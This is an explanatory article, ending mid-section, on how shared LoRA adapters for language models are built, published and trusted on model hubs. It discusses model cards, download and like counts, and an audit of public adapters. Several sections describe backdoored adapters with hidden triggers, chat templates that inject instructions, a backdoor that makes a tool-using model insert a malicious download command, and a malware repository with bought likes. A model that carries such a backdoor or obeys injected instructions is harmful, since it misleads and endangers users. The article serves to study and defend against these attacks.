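# Shared language-model adapters: how they spread and what model hubs check

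## Adapters, model hubs and the path from upload to use

An adapter is a small file of trained weights that changes how a language model behaves without replacing the model. People train adapters to give a model a writing style, have it play a fictional character, or improve its work on a narrow task such as turning questions into database queries. Many publish their adapters on a hub, a website where anyone can post or download models and adapters. Hugging Face is the largest hub for language models. Another hub, Civitai, developed around image generation. In what researchers call "share-and-play", a user downloads a stranger's adapter, a file of a few megabytes, attaches it to a model already on their computer and starts typing.

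Model hubs use most of their automated checks to find out whether an adapter file contains code that could damage or take over the computer. Users can learn almost nothing from a clean result about what the model will write once the adapter is in place.

### Base models, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. The model converts text into numbers, uses the matrices to transform them layer by layer, and predicts the next piece of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to shift its weights toward a desired behavior. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so it produces a second model as large as the first. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes nearly all of the weights and trains a small number of new ones, which make up the adapter. The original model is called the base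 model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has about eight billion weights, is a popular base model.

The commonest method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, write the adapted version of a weight matrix, here W′, as the original matrix plus a correction:

W′ = W + sBA

W is the base model's own matrix, with n rows and m columns, and it stays fixed during training. B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and m columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it entry by entry. Whoever trains the adapter chooses r, called the rank, and keeps it far below both n and m. The scaling factor s is a single number that controls the strength of the correction, and it generally depends on r. PEFT, Hugging Face's software library for making and loading adapters, normally computes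 s by dividing a setting named lora_alpha by the rank. The sample LoRA settings in Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* use 8 for both, so s equals 1.

The adapter saves space by storing A and B instead of their product. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B each hold 8 × 4096 = 32,768 numbers, so the adapter stores 65,536 numbers for that matrix, 1/256 of the original. A reduces the matrix's input to eight numbers and B expands those to 4096, so the adapter can change the matrix's output along at most eight directions. The change can still be large, because the formula doesn't limit the size of s or of the entries in A and B.

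An adapter usually covers many matrices. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, has 32 layers. Rank-8 corrections to two 4096 by 4096 matrices in each layer come to about 4.2 million numbers, or roughly 8 megabytes at two bytes each. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave a similar size in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, about 10 megabytes for a typical adapter on this model, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model itself. A few dozen training examples are often enough for an adapter to get a good result on a single task, according to the 2026 merging study by Liu and colleagues.

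### What an adapter repository holds

A repository is one published entry on a hub. When a user saves an adapter, the PEFT library writes three files, and training scripts often add the tokenizer's files.

| File | Contents | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| adapter_model.safetensors or adapter_model.bin | The matrices A and B for each adapted part of the model | The change in behavior |
| adapter_config.json | Settings: adapter type, name of the base model, rank, scaling, list of target matrices | Where and how strongly the loading program applies the weights |
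| Tokenizer files (optional) | Vocabulary, special markers, sometimes a chat template | How text becomes the sequence of numbers that the model reads |
| README.md | The model card, a page of documentation | What a human visitor learns; the loading program does not need it |

The two weight formats hold the same numbers but carry different risks. The older .bin format uses pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. Safetensors, now the default, stores only weights and descriptive data.

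The minimum settings file for a LoRA adapter, according to Hugging Face's guide, has two entries: the adapter type and the list of target matrices. The guide recommends including the base model's name but doesn't require it. Another field can specify the exact revision of the base model, but it is empty in both of the guide's sample files. The adapter's own name isn't stored in the weights, so anyone who loads the file can call it anything.

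According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the adapter checkpoints that its training software writes contain the adapter's weights and configuration but not the base model. An adapter file therefore has no behavior to examine until someone combines it with a base model, and different base models can give different results.

### From upload to use

According to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, a user publishes an adapter by logging in and calling one function, which sends it to the hub under a chosen name. The example adapter, made for a small Meta model, consists of a settings file and a 6.3-megabyte weight file. The uploader alone chooses the repository's name, writes its model card and declares the base model. Automated scanners check the files for dangerous code, but no reviewer has to approve the adapter before it goes public. In the attack that the 2024 paper by Liu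 and colleagues describes, the attacker uploads the file as any regular user would.

People looking for an adapter on Hugging Face can open a language model's "Adapter" tab, which lists the adapters that uploaders have declared as associated with it. The order of search results reflects likes, downloads and recent activity. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that adapter users are in an unusual position because no central authority supplies adapters. Few people would download an entire language model from an unknown account when Meta or Alibaba's Qwen team offers a well-tested one. But if a user wants a model to speak as a particular fictional character, the only supplier may be a stranger, and trying the stranger's file takes almost no effort. Role-playing communities on chat services such as Discord also share adapters outside the public hubs.

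After the download, a program on the user's machine reads the settings, obtains the base model and places each A and B beside the matrix it belongs to. At this point it mostly checks whether the matrices fit. Among public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the merging study by Liu and colleagues found some whose matrices had the wrong shape for the base model they declared, and others with abnormally large values or entries that were not valid numbers. A wrong shape normally produces an error, but a wrong base model whose matrices have the right shape may not. *Importing a Model*, a guide from Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, tells users to apply an adapter to the same base model its maker used, since otherwise they "will get erratic results".

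vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, has a similar gap. For one class of models the operator can state which of two layouts an adapter file uses, and according to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* the program does not inspect the file to confirm it. A wrong statement leads to garbage output with no error at loading. If the software can miss a scrambled file, it has no means of noticing a well-formed one whose behavior is unwelcome.

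The user can then merge the adapter into the base model by computing W + sBA once and saving the sum as the new weights. The merged model runs a little faster, but it is as large as the base model, and Hugging Face notes that the user can no longer disable or remove the adapter. Anyone who later receives the merged model sees an ordinary full-size model and learns about the adapter only if the publisher mentions it.

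Users can also merge several adapters, giving each its own coefficient, with a built-in function in the PEFT library. The benefit seems modest. Liu and colleagues tested 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 62 tasks. Individually, the best adapters improved on the base model by more than 5 percent on several tasks. Mixtures also beat the base model, but did little better than one new adapter trained on 100 examples of the task. When that new adapter was part of the mixture, replacing the public adapters with random numbers gave about the same performance. A pool of adapters trained on closely related tasks did help, so the weak result reflects which adapters are available on the hub, where a relevant one may not exist.

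People who download an adapter sometimes republish it in another form, which others can then download and use. An Ollama user can write a two-line recipe that names a base model and an adapter, build a combined model from it and upload the result to Ollama's site. Ollama says other people can then run the model with a single command. People also commonly republish adapters after converting them to GGUF, a single-file format that many programs for personal computers read. A typical example is *lora2-F16-GGUF*, uploaded by the account eravery, which had 140 downloads in a month. According to its card, which refers readers to the original repository for details, an online conversion tool produced the file.

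These go-betweens now handle a large share of downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a growing layer of organizations that compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4 percent of downloads of models created in the last year of that period, more than any original developer. Users often run a file published by someone other than the model's original developer.

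The remaining option is to keep the adapter separate and serve it beside others. vLLM can hold one base model and several adapters in memory, and each request specifies an adapter by name, as if it were a separate model. The server's operator chooses the adapters, and the user may know only a label such as "sql-lora". The operator can replace the weights behind a label while the server is running, a feature intended for training setups that update an adapter continuously.

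vLLM can even fetch an adapter from Hugging Face at the moment a request asks for it. The operator must switch this on and list the permitted repositories. Before loading, the program looks for the requested folder and for a settings file inside it. The vLLM documentation calls remote downloading insecure and unsuitable for production, and it restricts loading at runtime in general to isolated, fully trusted environments. These warnings are sensible, but they leave the operator to work out which adapters deserve trust in the first place.

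### The size and ownership of the hub

More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). In the 2025 data of Longpre and colleagues, 851,000 of 1.88 million models had reached 200 downloads, and these accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads. The remaining models, more than half of the total, had hardly any users who might have noticed a problem.

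How many of the entries are adapters depends on the method of counting. The merging study by Liu and colleagues puts the number of LoRAs on the hub in the hundreds of thousands, going by the software library that repositories declare. A plain search for the word "LoRA" in 2025 gave the LoRATK researchers a little over 36,000 results, probably because many adapters do not have the word in their names. The same researchers also counted the adapters listed for four widely adapted base models on May 8, 2025:

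| Base model | LoRA adapters | Other adapters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,836 | 73 | 1,909 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.2 | 896 | 40 | 936 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 783 | 67 | 850 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 796 | 52 | 848 |

All four base models date from 2023 or 2024, and the counts have changed since. The later merging study refers to more than 1,000 fine-tuned variants of the last model on the list. Its pool contained 958 adapters after the researchers dropped those that had no license information, were not in safetensors format, or were unusual or broken.

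On September 3, 2026, the chip maker Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) both reported that the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, and EconoTimes noted that regulators still had to clear it. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) said that in late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. The sale had not closed by December 4, 2026. Huang promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and listed safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve, but the announcement contains no specific change to how the hub checks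 uploads.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase or topic. Suppose an adapter improves a model's cooking advice, as described on its card, but whenever a question contains the trigger word "lighthouse", the model ends its answer with a sentence praising cinnamon. Someone could try the adapter on a thousand ordinary cooking questions and never see this backdoor.

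The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues expresses the idea as a function with separate branches. The model responds as a clean model would unless the input contains the trigger, in which case it produces whatever output the attacker trained into it. The attacker does not need to be present when this happens. The paper's example is an adapter for medical questions that recommends a certain brand whenever a user mentions a certain symptom. Such an adapter's usefulness helps the attack because it gives people a reason to download the file and recommend it to others.

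Attackers can choose from many kinds of trigger. The LoRATK paper by Liu and colleagues lists ordinary keywords, short phrases and rare strings of characters, and cites earlier work for the claim that nearly any reasonable phrase will work. The choice determines who sets the backdoor off. If the trigger is a made-up string, the backdoor stays dormant until someone who knows the string types it, but a politician's name will come up in the conversations of people who don't know it is a trigger. The paper also reports that an attacker can train a backdoor once and merge it into many useful adapters, so producing many infected files need not take much work.

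### Three carriers of harm

A repository can cause harm through code that runs on the computer, text added to the prompt, or behavior stored in the weights. These need different checks, and much confusion about whether a download is "safe" comes from treating them as one problem.

Malicious code is the danger most familiar from ordinary computer security. It can be in a pickle file or in a script that comes with the model, and it runs when the user loads the repository, before the model generates any text. It can do whatever the user's account has permission to do, such as reading files or installing other programs. Choosing safetensors removes this danger from the weight file, but not from any scripts that come with it.

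A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Its author can use it to add an instruction that the user never typed, which can influence the model's response even if the weights are clean. This tampering takes effect anew in every conversation, and someone who opens the template and knows what to look for can read it.

Behavior stored in an adapter's weights takes effect while the model computes its answer. Opening the file does not reveal that behavior, because the file contains only matrices of numbers, and no single number stands for "lighthouse" or "cinnamon". The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues concludes that users cannot directly verify whether someone has tampered with an adapter's weights, and that even popular adapters may be unsafe for this reason. The safetensors format does not protect against this, because it stores a backdoored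 matrix the same way as any other. People also tend to run adapters on their own machines, where, as the LoRATK paper points out, no company is monitoring the conversation and able to intervene.

Behavior in an adapter's weights can lead to running code if a user lets the model issue commands on the computer. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier such attack, TrojanPlugin, in which a backdoored adapter caused a tool-using model to insert a malicious download command. A scanner searching the adapter file for that command would find nothing, because the command does not exist until the model writes it.

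## What model cards and declared lineage establish

Most people who consider an adapter begin with its model card, which Hugging Face displays as the front page of the repository. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader should use the card to describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, how it was trained, the training data and the evaluation results. Short fields at the top give the base model, the license and other facts that the site can use for search filters. Some uploaders let their training software write the card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) points out that model cards, unlike scientific papers, have no peer review.

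A model card is the uploader's own statement. A repository may have no card, a card may leave out what a user needs to know, and even a complete card may be false. Researchers have counted cards and their sections across millions of repositories. None of the large surveys checked whether the cards were true, which would require running each model and comparing the results with its card.

### How many repositories have a card, and what is in it

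In October 2022, Liang and colleagues found cards in 32,111 of 74,970 repositories, about 43 percent. The repositories with cards received 90.5 percent of all downloads. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg later examined 1.86 million models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) and found cards for 67 percent of them. The median card had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Almost every model with a recorded parent or descendant had a card of some kind, so an adapter that names its base model will usually have one, and a user can learn very little from the card's existence alone.

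Liang and colleagues also searched the cards for keywords associated with the standard sections. Uploaders usually wrote about training and seldom about limitations or evaluation, although the most downloaded models had fuller cards:

| Section | All cards, 2022 | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
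| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Of the 639 model cards that covered environmental impact, 542 appeared to contain text that automatic training tools had inserted.

A more recent survey gives a similar figure for limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to extract information from 97,940 repositories with more than 100 downloads. The tool found a statement of limitations in 16.7 percent, an assessment of safety risks in 9.8 percent and the names of training datasets in 39 percent. It found a description in nearly every repository, but only 211 of these (0.22 percent) contained more than placeholder text.

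Some of these results probably reflect the tool more than the cards. The tool found no statement of intended use in any repository, which is hard to believe when Hugging Face's guide asks for one and Liang and colleagues had found many. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected which fields appear, and the 211 figure deserves the same caution. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives a better picture of technical sections, though from only 100 cards. More than 90 percent of those cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. More than 80 percent had nothing on interpretability, meaning how a person might understand the model's workings.

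Adapter users also have less documentation to rely on, because model cards get shorter from one generation of models to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30 percent of derivative models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". These phrases appeared on the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters but not of merged or compressed models, which suggests that training libraries wrote them. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) adds that the card of an adapter or other derivative often extends the base model's card. The benchmark scores or safety tests on an adapter's card may therefore describe the base model without the adapter.

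Cards may affect downloads even when the model doesn't change. Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for them, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the control group showed no significant change. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent in the control group.

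The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but this does not explain the difference very well, because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart and both three-week periods included the holiday. If the 29 percent rise was real, users were responding to the description alone. An uploader can copy someone else's card instead of writing one, as happened in the Open-OSS case that the next section covers.

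### How a family tree gets its branches

Hugging Face also displays a model's lineage as a family tree, showing the model it came from and the models derived from it. The site builds the tree from the base-model field on each card. It infers whether the new entry is an adapter, a fine-tuned model, a compressed copy or a merge, and the uploader can override the result. If nobody fills in the field, the model is missing from the tree. In August 2024 davanstrien, a Hugging Face employee, proposed filling it in on another account's repository, in *Add base_model metadata*, so that the model would appear in the tree. A maintainer accepted the change.

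Laufer and colleagues could study only the relationships that people had recorded. They compared the licenses of 320,065 recorded pairs of parent and child models and found that 15 percent of the pairs had different licenses. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licenses to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma license requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the Gemma terms, which forbid certain uses. When uploaders declared a different license for a Gemma derivative, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such provisions. Laufer and colleagues note that some of these changes may violate the original terms. If so, a user who relied on the child's license field would be misinformed about terms they could easily check on the parent's card.

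Agreement between a card and the family tree is weak evidence that either is correct. One task in HuggingBench, a research benchmark, is to predict the base model of a derived model. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, found that reading the derived model's card worked nearly as well as the best reported method, which uses a network of known relationships. But the benchmark takes its correct answers from the hub's records. The result therefore shows that uploaders tend to name the same base model in the card and in the hub's records, and they could be wrong in both.

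Podstawski also found that three of the benchmark's four relationship files connected facts, including lineage, to the wrong models. In two of them, no model had a correct fact attached. All the files had passed 34 format checks, because every identifier was valid even when it belonged to something else.

Lineage can also leave traces in the weights. Suppose someone merges an adapter into a base model and publishes the result without naming either. Anyone who suspects a particular base model can subtract its weights W from the published weights W′. If the guess is right, the difference is sBA, apart from rounding errors. For a rank-8 adapter, the two matrices then differ along at most eight directions, whereas those of independently trained models would differ along thousands. Such a low-rank difference is strong evidence that the models are related. It does not show which came first, because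 subtracting in the opposite order gives a matrix of the same rank, or reveal the adapter's training data or purpose.

This comparison does not work on a separate adapter file, which lacks W. The shapes of A and B can't always identify the base model either, because some models, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, have the same architecture. For many adapters, the uploader's declaration is the best available evidence.

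### An audit of public adapters

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, set out to measure how much of its existing ability a model loses when someone merges several public adapters into it. Some of their candidate adapters turned out to be unsuitable from the start, so they proposed two checks. One compares the base model named in the adapter's settings file with the model that the user intends to modify, and requires an exact match. The other measures the overall size N of the weight update:

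N = √( Σ ‖sBA‖² )

Here ‖sBA‖² is the sum of the squared entries in one matrix's update, and Σ adds these sums across every matrix the adapter changes. An adapter passes if N is greater than 1.0.

Two candidates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed. The first, which its uploader offered as a programming adapter, had an N of 0.02. On ten short prompts, it never changed the model's most likely next token. The second, Llama-3-8B-Abomination-LORA from the account Blackroot, had an N of 46. Its settings file correctly named Llama 3 as the base model, but its hub page, according to Aharon and colleagues, described it as compatible with Llama 3.1.

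To estimate how common such problems are, the researchers searched Hugging Face for LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, shuffled the results, and took 40 for each model. Six of the 80 adapters passed, all for Llama. The researchers could not load 18. Among the 62 they could load, 41 (66 percent) named a different base model and 11 (18 percent) had an update below the threshold. At least four more Llama adapters failed for reasons not given in the published counts.

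Aharon and colleagues counted a mismatch whenever an adapter's declared base model differed from the model they had searched for, so the 66 percent is not the share of uploaders who named the wrong base. A search for Mistral 7B adapters also finds those for versions 0.1 and 0.2, and an adapter correctly labeled for version 0.2 counted as a mismatch. This explains why 26 of the 27 loadable Mistral adapters were mismatches, compared with 15 of 35 for Llama. If the researchers compared names as literally as they describe, an adapter that named another account's copy of the identical model would also count as a mismatch.

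The researchers acknowledge that a mismatched adapter may work well on its own base model. They also acknowledge that Hugging Face's search ranking affected which adapters could enter the sample, but argue that a real user would see the same selection. The sample gives a rough idea of how often someone who searches by model name and takes a result without reading its settings would get an unsuitable adapter. When the researchers repeated the exercise with two smaller Llama models and Qwen2.5 7B, 12 of 120 adapters passed, but that result has the same limitation because they used the same search method.

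The base-model check also depends on the uploader's honesty and care, since an adapter with a false declaration would pass. Liu and colleagues found only occasional shape conflicts in their merging study, but a falsely labeled Llama 3 adapter would have had the right shape, so it would not have caused a conflict. Neither study gives a rate of false declarations.

Aharon and colleagues then tested how much the two rejected adapters affected a merge. They added the updates together at full strength and gave the merged models GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems:

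| Adapters merged into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| Four that passed the audit | 61.5% |
| The same four, plus the near-zero adapter | 61.2% |
| The same four, plus the Llama 3 adapter | 38.1% |
| The same four, plus both rejected adapters | 36.7% |
| Two that passed and both rejected adapters | 49.1% |

The last row shows the mixture the researchers had before the audit. It scored 21.7 points below the unmodified model, while the four audited adapters scored 9.2 points below it. The choice of adapters caused more than half of the loss that had seemed to come from merging, and the adapter made for Llama 3 accounted for nearly all of that share.

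The experiment by Aharon and colleagues supports the conclusion that this particular adapter did the damage, but not their claim that the mismatch between base models was to blame. They report no test of the adapter on Llama 3, its intended base model. The adapter's update was nearly three times the size of the largest among the audited adapters, so it might have harmed Llama 3's arithmetic too.

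The size check may also have mislabeled some of the 11 adapters that failed it as inactive. One audited adapter with an N of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.0, lowered the GSM8K score by 5.3 points on its own. An adapter slightly below the threshold could have a comparable effect.

A quick test of behavior would not have exposed the Llama 3 adapter, so a line in the settings file was more useful. On the ten short prompts, the model's most likely next token stayed the same 80 percent of the time, exactly as often as with the audited programming adapter.

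### From the card to the behavior

If a model card describes an adapter as improving a model's programming, a user has to make several assumptions to conclude that the adapter will do so without unwelcome effects.

A model card's description applies only if it is about that adapter, rather than a template or a passage from the base model's card. The user also has to run the adapter as the uploader intended, with the same base model and scaling and without other adapters that interfere.

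The uploader must also know what the adapter does. Someone who trains an adapter on programming examples may sincerely call it a programming adapter without comparing it with the base model. All four audited Llama adapters had passed both checks, but their labels did not guarantee better performance. On HumanEval, a test of programming, the model scored 59.8 percent with the programming adapter and 62.8 percent without it. The math adapter raised the score on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, from 15.4 to 16.4 percent, which is within the margin of error, and lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7 points. The researchers did not test the medical adapter on medical questions.

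Hugging Face can confirm one kind of performance claim, a benchmark score. According to its *Evaluation Results*, a score can carry a "verified" badge if the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service with a particular testing program. Other scores come from the uploader or other users. The badge is good evidence that a model achieved the score, but it covers only the questions in that benchmark.

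An accurate model card can still omit a backdoor. The cooking adapter with the "lighthouse" trigger does improve cooking advice, so its uploader could write a card in which every sentence is true, include a real test score and not mention the backdoor. Aharon and colleagues describe backdoors as a separate safety problem, and their checks would not find this one, because a harmful adapter can have the right base model and an update of ordinary size.

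A defender of model cards could reply that most errors are careless, and that people who document their work well probably do the rest of it well too. Some evidence supports this. Aharon and colleagues found problems that look like mislabeling and failed training, and they report no sign of malice. Good documentation practices also tend to occur together. Erfan and colleagues found that 49 percent of models with both a linked paper and a named dataset also had documented technical limitations, compared with 7 percent of models with neither. If two uploaders are both honest, a fuller card is a sensible reason to prefer one's adapter over the other's. The declared base model and license are worth reading whatever else the card contains.

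But these figures relate one part of the documentation to another, so they do not show that well-documented adapters behave as described. A good card also takes little effort to produce. In the download trial, one employee produced cards for models that other people had made, and these cards averaged 597 words, compared with 521 for the 100 most downloaded models. An attacker who has already trained a backdoored adapter could do the same in less than an hour, and if the more favorable half of that trial is right, the card would increase downloads.

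## What likes, downloads and trending ranks establish

A user who distrusts an uploader's description can look at how other people have responded to the adapter. Hugging Face shows likes and downloads on a model's page, and visitors can sort search results by likes, downloads or "trending". An uploader can't simply type in these figures, as they can the text of a model card. But the figures measure something narrower than many visitors probably assume.

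### How the hub counts

A like is one click by a logged-in user. The number on the page is the total since the repository appeared, and users can like a model without downloading or running it.

The usual download figure covers the last 30 days. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain "query files" in each repository. For an adapter, the query file may be the settings file, adapter_config.json, so the count can rise without anyone fetching the weights. A request also counts when a program asks only for details about a file, for example to check that its saved copy is current. One person who starts the same program every morning can therefore add many downloads in a month.

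Automated software can add far more. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, whose developers' automatic tests download OPT-125M, a small Meta model that few people actually use. The effect is visible in a list of the most downloaded language models on September 30, 2025, which Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, compiled:

| Model | Downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|
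| GPT-2 | 11,567,187 | 2,958 |
| OPT-125M | 8,105,841 | 218 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 8,073,896 | 311 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7,192,139 | 4,689 |

OPT-125M had more downloads than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the Llama model had more than 21 times as many likes.

Download counts can also rise without anyone trying to inflate them. Someone who copies a whole repository containing several GGUF files adds a download for each file. In an older forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model that nobody had used showed about 11 downloads. A Hugging Face employee confirmed that the company's own hosted service was raising the count when it loaded a model.

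The count can also be too low. In *Downloads not being tracked*, HyperX-Sentience reported that the site counted downloads for some of its LoRAs but not others, and suspected that it missed downloads of the weight file alone. The all-time total has also fallen, which should never happen. A user who recorded it daily found that the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped by 10.4 percent in five days in June 2026, and the totals for two Qwen models by 8.6 and 3.6 percent. In the resulting thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), an employee called this a known issue that the team was working on.

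Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, corrected for repeated requests by counting at most one download per user per day, which required internal records. For datasets, Hugging Face counts all the files one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats* page. The corresponding page for models describes no such grouping.

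The trending order ranks repositories by recent popularity, but Hugging Face does not seem to publish the formula. When a user asked in the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?* whether it considers recent downloads, updates or likes, another replied that it was "probably not publicized". Curiosity about a new release would presumably raise its rank before many people knew whether it was any good.

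### How people choose models

Researchers know little about how much weight users give to these numbers. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang and colleagues (2023) interviewed Hugging Face users about how they reuse models and what makes them trust one. They considered popularity signals and other attributes, including provenance, or how well a person can trace where a model came from. They contacted the 50 paying and 50 regular users who had published the most models, and those who took part had published between 4 and 2,500 each. These participants were probably more careful and better informed than someone looking for an adapter that imitates a fictional character. The study covered pre-trained models in general, and there seems to be no comparable study of adapter users.

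The evidence for ordinary software is better. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies in which developers used a project's stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, to decide whether to adopt it. In the same literature, stars correlated only moderately with actual use.

Popularity is an unreliable guide to a model's quality, too. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that german-sentiment-bert, a model that classifies text as positive or negative, ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and misses, on one of the study's easier tests. The model is for German, so many of its users may be satisfied with it. A high download rank can mean that many people have a particular need, which a new user may not share.

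### What popular models have in common

In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated which features of a repository are associated with popularity. They started with all 2.67 million public model repositories as of February 28, 2026, then excluded those less than 180 days old, which had not had time to collect likes, and those under 300 MiB, which often contained no model. Of the 967,002 that remained, they studied only the 66,909 (6.9 percent) with two or more likes. The other 93 percent had at most one like each, so their like counts give a prospective user almost no information.

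In the sample, the correlation between models' download and like rankings was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship, so the two measures evidently reflect different things. Compressed models made up 14.7 percent of the most liked group and 31.1 percent of the least liked, but their share hardly differed between the most and least downloaded groups. Wu and colleagues suggest that people download a compressed copy because they need it but reserve their likes for the original.

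The researchers then compared the top 10 percent of models with the bottom 80 percent on 31 features. Popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub projects. The median card length was 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones when ranked by downloads, and 483 and 240 when ranked by likes. Given one popular and one unpopular model, a program trained on these features would score the popular one higher about 86 percent of the time for downloads and 85 percent for likes. Card length was its most useful feature for both measures, and the size of the model files also ranked near the top.

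None of the 31 features describes what a model writes. The closest is whether the uploader listed any performance results, and this was not among the ten most useful features for either measure. Wu and colleagues warn that their results don't establish causes. A good model card may attract users, or a respected laboratory may attract users and also write good cards. The study did not control for an uploader's reputation.

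The results may not apply to adapters, because the study excluded anything under 300 MiB and most adapters are far smaller than that. The program was also less accurate when Wu and colleagues trained it on one kind of model or uploader and tested it on another.

### Open-OSS/privacy-filter and bought popularity

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. An attacker soon published an imitation in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main change was an added instruction to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The copied card gave the fake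 repository the kind of documentation that Wu and colleagues associate with popular models.

The repository reached first place in the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, said these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is clearest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had usernames made of a first and last name followed by three digits, and another 153 had an adjective and a noun followed by four digits. It is hard to imagine 98.5 percent of an ordinary audience choosing such names, though some real people do. Some of the accounts also followed another user, anthfu, who had published six repositories with nearly the same malicious script.

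HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads. The total averages just under four requests per second, which a single computer could produce. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people ran the script. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

It is unclear how common bought popularity is on Hugging Face, but He and colleagues have measured it on GitHub, where sellers offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. The researchers built a tool to search GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single project and then does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same projects within the same short periods.

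The tool identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars. After excluding projects that had probably received a few fake stars without asking for them, 18,617 projects appeared to have run a fake-star campaign. These campaigns peaked in July 2024, when 16.66 percent of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had one. The tool may have flagged some projects wrongly, since it relies on unusual patterns and has no access to private account data. But GitHub had already deleted 90 percent of the suspected projects, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. Their names suggest that most offered malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. In a sample of the suspected projects still online, AI projects were the largest group after spam and phishing.

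Only 78 of the 18,617 projects appeared in the available records of GitHub's trending page. Those records cover only five programming languages, so the true number is probably higher, but He and colleagues conclude that GitHub's ranking filters out most projects with bought stars. Hugging Face's ranking did not filter out Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which reached first place. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that a model can rank first without anyone having checked its files.

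### Would someone have noticed?

If thousands of people have used an adapter, it is reasonable to conclude that it doesn't have certain faults, because one of them would have noticed. If an adapter made a model write gibberish, its users would find out in the first conversation, and a few would probably complain on the repository's discussion page.

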